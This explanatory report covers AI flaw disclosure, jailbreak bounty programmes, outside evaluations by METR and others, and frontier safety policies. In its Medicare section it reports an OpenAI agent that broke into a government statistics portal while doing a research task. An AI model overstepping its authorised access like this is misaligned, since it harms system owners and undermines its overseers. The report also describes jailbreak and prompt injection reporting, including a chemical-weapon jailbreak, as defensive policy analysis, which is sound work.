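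A better test would be a narrow audit of a fault that is expensive to fix. If outsiders showed that a particular company's most capable model was easy to steal, the finding would be as specific and embarrassing as those in Gender Shades, but the repair might take years and slow the company's research. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations allow a weaker version of this test. The institute has asked Mistral to publish a safety policy, which would take little effort, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's own safety advisers, which would reduce those leaders' power. If companies' responses depend mainly on how much they have to give up, Mistral is more likely to comply than OpenAI.

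## Has the security field's disclosure practice carried over to AI?

The Gender Shades researchers' private warning to companies follows a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed or announced period. Individuals with no money or customers used this practice to change how large software companies behave. AI developers have adopted part of it. They generally accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs, but most either refuse reports of ways around a model's safeguards or accept them only under a promise of secrecy.

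### Five working days

On 12 June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy posted a message to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published software flaws. Vendors had been complaining that researchers gave them no chance to fix flaws, or broke an unwritten rule about giving notice. The message, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), announced a written rule that bound only its author, who promised to follow it and invited others to use or change it.

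More than 400 suggestions came in, and that October the hacker released a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000). It has five main steps:

1. The researcher emails the vendor about the flaw, trying several likely addresses if the vendor lists none.
2. The vendor has five working days to reply. If it doesn't, the researcher should publish.
3. If the vendor replies, the researcher helps it reproduce the flaw and is encouraged to hold off publishing while the vendor has good reasons for delay.
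4. The vendor sends an update at least every five working days. If it goes silent for longer, the researcher may publish.
5. The vendor credits the researcher, and ideally the two announce the flaw and the fix together.

Vendors had five days to reply, so a vendor that kept talking could have much longer to make the repair. Researchers were not supposed to ask for money, which might look like extortion. The document ends with a list of questions, including one from a hypothetical vendor demanding more than five days. The answer is that vendors have no right to any notice, and that "this document hopes to provide you with at least 5".

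The hacker could say this because a researcher who held an unpublished flaw could embarrass the vendor at any moment. That leverage was more than a demonstration, because a vendor that ignored the email would suffer for it, but it wasn't market power. The policy was a demonstration mainly to other researchers, who saw that they could announce their terms in advance and keep to them, and who could easily copy it. Small actors can evidently put pressure on a large company when they know something it wants kept quiet, provided the company believes they will publish.

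### Coordinators and deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of security flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. A coordinator helps most when one flaw affects many vendors or when a vendor won't answer a researcher it doesn't know. The center's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) compares the reactions of vendors new to the process to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger. But it also says that, for ordinary computers and software, most vendors and researchers had settled into a routine in which the vendor gets some time before publication.

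Many researchers now announce a fixed timetable for disclosure. The security firm Rapid7 (2022) tells CERT/CC about a flaw after 15 days and publishes after 60, though it grants reasonable extensions. MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows 90 days as a guideline, and longer if the vendor keeps MDSec informed.

The 90-day deadline owes much to Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It generally published a flaw when the 90 days ran out, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Google is a large company, so its researchers could withstand pressure from a vendor like Microsoft far better than a lone hacker could. Small actors established that a researcher may set terms for disclosure, but Google deserves much of the credit for making vendors take the deadline seriously.

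### Does publication speed up patches?

The best-known evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so. Publishing the flaw multiplied that likelihood by nearly two and a half. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that immediate publication brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests a trusted go-between is useful.

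Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, plotted the raw data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that published flaws took longer to patch than those only the vendor knew about. The blogger suggested this was because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model.

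That conclusion looks mistaken. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means that the patch comes sooner, and the coefficient for private reporting is positive, as are those for severity and open-source software. If so, the 35% means that vendors patched privately reported flaws at a faster rate, as the raw data suggest. The blogger also admitted that the model fitted poorly, so the analysis doesn't refute Arora and colleagues, though it shows how much their result depends on adjusting correctly for which flaws researchers chose to publish.

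Neither analysis measures the effect of the threat of publication. If vendors fix privately reported flaws quickly because they expect publication, a comparison of private and published flaws may show no difference even though the threat is working. A better test would compare private reports that set a publication deadline with similar reports that didn't.

### What AI researchers asked for

Someone who bought a program in 2000 could take it apart at home without the vendor knowing, but testing a leading AI model usually requires an account, which the company can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that researchers acting in good faith had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Based on informal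 discussions with colleagues, they also described researchers who avoided the riskiest topics or shared results only with close contacts. Many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programmes.

The 23 researchers, most of them at American universities, asked companies for two promises in March 2024, and an open letter made the same request. The first, a legal safe harbour, was that a company would not sue people who tested its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, was that it would not suspend their accounts for this testing. Since people with bad intentions might also claim to be researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits vouch for applicants, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Ordinary security research offered a precedent, as the US Department of Justice had said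 in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for doing such research in good faith.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a proposal that a larger group of 34 authors made in March 2025. The group offered a standard report form and legal wording that developers could copy, and asked developers to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. It also proposed a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. AI flaws often carry over from one company's model to another's, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave its rivals' users exposed. The group included people from Google and Microsoft, which makes this less of an outsiders' campaign than the first proposal.

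Some of the same researchers then built a working version, FLARE-AI, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It lets anyone send a single report to several organisations, though only a few had agreed to receive reports when it launched in July 2026. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC will review reports it receives through the system and arrange disclosure with affected developers where warranted. FLARE-AI relies on demonstration alone, since no developer has to respond.

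The legal promise has gone further, at least on paper. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim. People from HackerOne had worked on the 34-author proposal, so the idea probably came from that proposal, though the company already had a similar safe harbour for ordinary software. HackerOne (2026) listed Anthropic among its customers in its announcement but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. It also did not mention a guarantee against account suspension, which was half of what the researchers had asked for in 2024.

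### Which flaws companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the broadest survey of AI companies' reporting rules, examined 264 companies. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% had a policy that mentioned AI. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

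A company with a reporting channel won't necessarily accept every report. The table shows how many times Piao and colleagues found a type of flaw explicitly included in or excluded from a policy.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hijacking a model through text it reads (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
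| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most want to hear about flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. They are much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, which users exploit themselves and which may harm someone else. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, a reason that is much weaker if the user is asking for help with a weapon. It also excluded them because preventing them completely may be infeasible. That reason has some force, since a patch usually fixes a software bug for good, but blocking one way around a safeguard may leave others open.

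Seven companies revised their rules on AI flaws in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024, the year of the safe harbour proposal. But many companies were adding generative AI to their products in those years and would have needed new rules even without the proposal. Piao and colleagues also found that companies tended to address AI flaws after those flaws had appeared in academic research and real incidents.

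In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems even when they aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The 34 authors had recommended much the same a year earlier, but OpenAI didn't credit them. The programme covers attacks that hijack another user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks, those that defeat its safeguards on biology, in a separate private programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

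### Buying the right to publish

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mainly criticises these agreements. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several frontier developers. They report that OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications, and that Anthropic's equivalent programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. A vendor that went silent under RFPolicy lost control of the timing of disclosure, but a developer can stay silent indefinitely under these agreements because it has in effect bought the researcher's right to publish.

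There is a good argument for some secrecy. Users can respond to a published browser flaw by installing a patch or switching browsers. If a researcher publishes a way to get weapons advice from a model, attackers can use it, but potential victims can't use the information to protect themselves. A conscientious researcher would therefore never carry out a threat to publish such a method, and the developer knows this, so the threat that worked on software vendors is weakest for the most dangerous AI flaws.

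In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gave for such reports and received only an automatic reply. Following RFPolicy would have meant publishing after five working days, which would have been reckless. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that they dispute how serious a flaw is and decide on their own when to fix it. FAR.AI is Gleave's organisation and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the restrictions he and Barton-Cooper quote come from the developers' own terms.

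Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that keeps the prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a deadline had passed, so the developer would again face a public deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent body to receive reports and judge their severity.

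One programme comes close to this. Anthropic lets anyone report jailbreaks that defeat the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they may publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers about the same flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they have.

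Anthropic opened the channel after the US government shut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak of this kind. Its programme for biological and other weapons remained closed, and no government had intervened there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. This seems the best explanation, since the risks from biological weapons are at least as serious. Researchers had worked out what a good channel should look like, but Anthropic seems to have adopted one because a government threatened its access to the market.

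### When developers find the flaws

Frontier developers now find flaws in other people's systems too, so they have to decide how much notice to give. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduces the expected amount of computation needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

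Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, when it also notified the US standards agency's public mailing list. The designers helped to verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026), and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that they then withdrew HAWK. Outsiders didn't have to trust either party because, as the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) pointed out, anyone could run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys.

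This was coordinated disclosure much as a security researcher would do it, but it was an easy case. Publishing the attack endangered no one, because nobody was using HAWK, and was good publicity for Anthropic's model. Anthropic acknowledged that a flaw in cryptography already in use would raise harder questions and said governments, academics and industry should help answer them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that newer standards don't share the weaknesses, and urged everyone to move to those standards faster.

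The companies followed the first half of the usual practice by privately warning someone who could act and then telling the public how to protect itself, but they gave no date for publishing the rest. CERT/CC's guide had already raised part of the difficulty, which is the question of who owns an algorithm. A flaw in widely used mathematics has no single vendor to notify, as a browser flaw does. It affects every organisation that relies on the mathematics, and replacing it takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Secrecy is easy to justify in the meantime, but it prevents outsiders from checking the finding as they could with HAWK.

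### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was much slower to give notice when its own agent had caused the problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the company did not tell the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

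OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Services Australia opened it the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The Australian government therefore added its own delays, though they were much shorter than OpenAI's. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

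The email followed the form of coordinated disclosure. It described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had been able to do, and offered evidence and a briefing. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But a researcher who sends such an email has usually only found a vulnerability, whereas OpenAI's agent had already exploited one. Services Australia needed to know immediately that the agent had entered its system so that it could assess the damage itself. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for the AI safety legislation it hopes to introduce in 2027, which could legally require prompt notice.

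## Do leading developers use outside evaluations and tools?

Leading developers use tests that outsiders built and publish outsiders' results in their system cards. There is much less evidence that those results changed which models the developers released or how they protected those models. Tests stay useful longer than flaw reports, which lose most of their use once the developer has fixed the flaw, because anyone with access can run a test again on the next model.

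### Why a free tool can become a standard

Suppose researchers want to run 200 safety tests on models from five companies. Each company's models take requests slightly differently, so researchers working separately might have to write 1,000 connectors, one for each pairing of a test and a company. With a shared framework, they write 200 tests and five connectors, 205 pieces in all. An extra test then takes a developer very little work to run, so lack of time is no longer a good excuse for skipping it.

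The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released its testing tool Inspect for free in May 2024. AISI's instructions show the same test script running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with little changed except the model's name. A companion library opened with dozens of ready-made tests and now holds more than 200. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes the library as a joint project with two outside organisations.

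Most of the users AISI highlights are other testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it. AISI mentions companies among the users but names no frontier developer. Inspect has therefore become something like a professional standard among evaluators, and it reaches developers partly through METR, when they give it a model to test. Because a government paid for Inspect, it is a poor example of what a group without money can do.

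EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is a better example. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a collective of online volunteers, and its Harness lets researchers score many models with the same code. In 2023 Hugging Face, which used the Harness for its public ranking of open models, investigated why Meta's LLaMA was scoring lower on a well-known multiple-choice exam than Meta had reported. The largest version scored about 49% with the Harness's code and about 64% with the exam creators' code. The model and questions were the same, but the Harness compared the probabilities the model gave to each full answer, while the original code compared only those for the letters A to D. Without shared code, a company can raise its score this much by choosing how to mark the exam, and readers may not notice.

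The Harness spread mainly among makers of open models. Many of its tests need the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, so the Harness can't run those tests on their models, which keeps it from setting a standard for those companies.

### A test of virology

Developers of closed models did adopt a test built by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, and many include images. In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

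OpenAI included virology questions from SecureBio in its system card for o3 that month, and Anthropic used the test on Claude Opus 4 in May. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The SecureBio test plausibly influenced that decision, but Anthropic weighed the virology score alongside several other results, including its own trials. Its existing safety policy also already specified what to do if it could not rule out the danger.

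The test probably succeeded more because developers could not easily make it themselves than because of its price. Writing it took dozens of specialists, and a company that trains language models has little other use for them. SecureBio has remained an outside evaluator since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators, along with METR and the consulting firm Accenture.

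### Yardsticks that developers quote

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 should complete half of all four-hour tasks, about 88% of one-hour tasks, and about 27% of eight-hour tasks.

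METR, a nonprofit, gave the industry a unit for comparing models, the horizon, that readers with no technical training could follow. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In August 2025 OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, in that model's system card. In a November 2026 report on AI's research abilities, METR found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

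Quoting a time horizon may help governments and the public see how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't require a developer to change anything it does, and a long time horizon is good advertising.

Anthropic has gone further with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. It built its own version, called AECI, to track its models, including unreleased ones. This is good evidence of influence by the tests set out earlier, because Anthropic kept Epoch's name and method and used them in its own work. METR also relied on this index in the autumn of 2026 to measure Anthropic's progress.

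### When outsiders review the company's reasoning

METR has checked developers' arguments as well as their models since at least 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. Outside testing in 2026 led OpenAI to widen its internal monitoring of AI agents.

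In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because METR's own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

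METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. A revision would change what the company published, but the review could not have delayed the model's release because the model was already on sale. Better surveys might still improve a later decision.

METR also tests some models before release. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and wrote that METR's findings were consistent with that rating, so the findings gave the company no reason to change anything. The rating that did change in that card, for harm from misaligned behaviour, changed because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

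The table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 has a separate section for METR. METR (2026) evaluated the model without pay and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before METR published them, and are based on ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR directs readers to a different assessment, for which it had much more access to the company.

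### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That assessment took place between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. They saw training compute figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

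METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

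METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress can require work on better methods to speed up by more than that. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so work on them must go three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

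Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and those have not multiplied at the same rate. If research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, in the form

output = √(labour × compute),

then tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the necessary boost to researchers at four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that the easier discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Her model is very simple, and she calls the result very uncertain, but it shows how much an outsider can work out from one published number.

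### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states in the report that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the central finding on trust, including most of the reasons for believing that AI caused the acceleration.

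METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR had reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The difference is most likely because the autumn team was looking at how Anthropic improves its models, which is what rivals most want to know. If so, developers will usually be least willing to publish the best evidence about the speed of AI progress.

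METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

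### What Anthropic did next

The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Cotra, reading the larger assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

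Early that week, Anthropic had said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement and its move towards METR's position both suggest that METR had some influence. But Anthropic was evidently close to the same conclusion before METR published, and its stated reasons did not require it to agree with METR about the present. It was also nine days from selling shares to the public, when a company has strong legal reasons not to understate a known risk. AP (2026) had reported METR's finding to a general audience on the day of publication, which would have made silence awkward.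 METR probably made the announcement come sooner, but Anthropic would probably have made it eventually anyway.

Mowshowitz thinks METR's report mostly confirmed what an attentive reader could already see. Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 in its system card for an earlier model, and METR raised that to 1.9 by including newer internal models. In his view, METR contributed most by vouching for the figure as an outsider. That still has value, because many researchers who had doubted the companies' warnings, including some at METR, changed their minds when METR agreed with the companies.

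### Who decides what the tester sees

Anthropic presents this kind of access as a new norm. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and asked other developers to do the same. METR's team had arrived a month earlier, which suggests that METR helped show the idea was workable. But Anthropic also cites an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the government was asking for much the same thing.

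Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks cannot remove those supervisors, but Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges rightly objects. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might cause it to lose access to companies in future. It also acknowledged that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

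*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that auditors should see things like the cancelled check, and lists compute allocation among the information that companies should open to them. It divides audits into four levels of assurance. The first, the best that companies and evaluators had managed by January 2026, relies heavily on what the company supplies. The second requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

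METR's autumn assessment has much in common with the second level, which Brundage and colleagues had set as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That would be quick progress for a proposal only months old. But several of the proposal's dozens of contributors work for METR and other organisations that would carry out the audits, so it may have described where the field was already heading.

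Brundage and colleagues also report that developers and evaluators usually sign individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A reader who finds five favourable outside results in a system card cannot tell whether the company commissioned five tests or ten. To limit developers' influence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Enforcing any of these would require somebody with more power than METR. Mowshowitz endorses the blunter remedy of having Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment.

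### Tests that nobody may be using

Most outsiders who build tests never get as far as arguing over redactions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, on topics including bias, toxicity and mental health. The builders hoped developers would use the benchmarks to improve their models, or that others would use them to hold developers to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether any developer had adopted it.

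The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for real decisions at their companies. They relied on internal testing, in which staff try to make the model misbehave, and on records and complaints from users. One participant said that companies can use a good score to say their product is fine, but face no clear consequences for a bad one. He saw many published safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign.

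Five interviews cannot show what the whole industry does, especially as Li and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts. Their participants also worked on subjects where experts disagree about the right answer. The builder of the mental health benchmark held repeated group discussions to get clinicians to agree on what counted as harm. A virologist can judge with more confidence whether a model has correctly explained a failed experiment, which gives a company weaker grounds for disputing the result. This may be one reason why SecureBio's test appeared in system cards and many bias benchmarks did not.

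Even a successful test becomes less useful over time. Once its questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and once every leading model scores near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them. METR found that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index were increasingly close to that point, and it has had to write longer and harder tasks to keep measuring time horizons. An outside group that wants developers to keep using its test has to keep paying to rebuild it, while the models improve faster than its budget is likely to grow.

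## How did a nonprofit's safety-policy template reach companies and law?

An outside test is more likely to delay a release if the developer has decided in advance what result would make it wait. Developers set this out in a frontier safety policy, a published plan that states which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. METR, a small nonprofit then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve companies have since published such policies, and three American states have passed laws that require them. METR also wanted companies to promise to stop if their safeguards fell behind, but that promise has fared much worse.

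### The if-then structure

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, lists five components of a good policy. Limits are the test results that would make it unsafe to continue. Protections are the safeguards that current models need. Evaluation is the testing that would give early warning of danger. Response is what the developer does if capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, including pausing. Accountability is how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its commitments.

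In METR's main example, tests show that a new model could guide a would-be terrorist in making a biological weapon. The developer then has to stop everyone, including its own staff, from getting that help. It also has to protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) well enough that no one can steal them and run the model without restrictions.

| Can it block misuse? | Can it prevent theft? | What the developer does |
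|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carries on |
| No | Yes | Does not deploy the model, even internally |
| Yes | No | Secures the weights as well as it can, and develops no more such models until security improves |
| No | No | Both of the above |

METR hoped the template would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe would get a pause if tests showed one coming, and those who thought the worry was premature would give up nothing until then. METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

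The template's escape clause let a developer continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

METR's claim to have prototyped the approach seems sound, even though Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. METR had been consulting several parties on the idea, and the two documents share an unusual name as well as the if-then structure. Anthropic's 2026 account of the policy's influence doesn't mention METR.

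Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model would need level 3, or ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first used these stricter safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them.

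### What other companies copied

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more have since joined. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The table lists METR's original components beside the features the report found.

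| Component in 2023 | Features in the twelve policies, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds (9) |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployment (12), security for model weights (11) |
| Evaluation | Timing of tests (9), effort to bring out a model's full abilities (7) |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment (9), conditions for halting development (8) |
| Accountability | Some form of oversight (12) |

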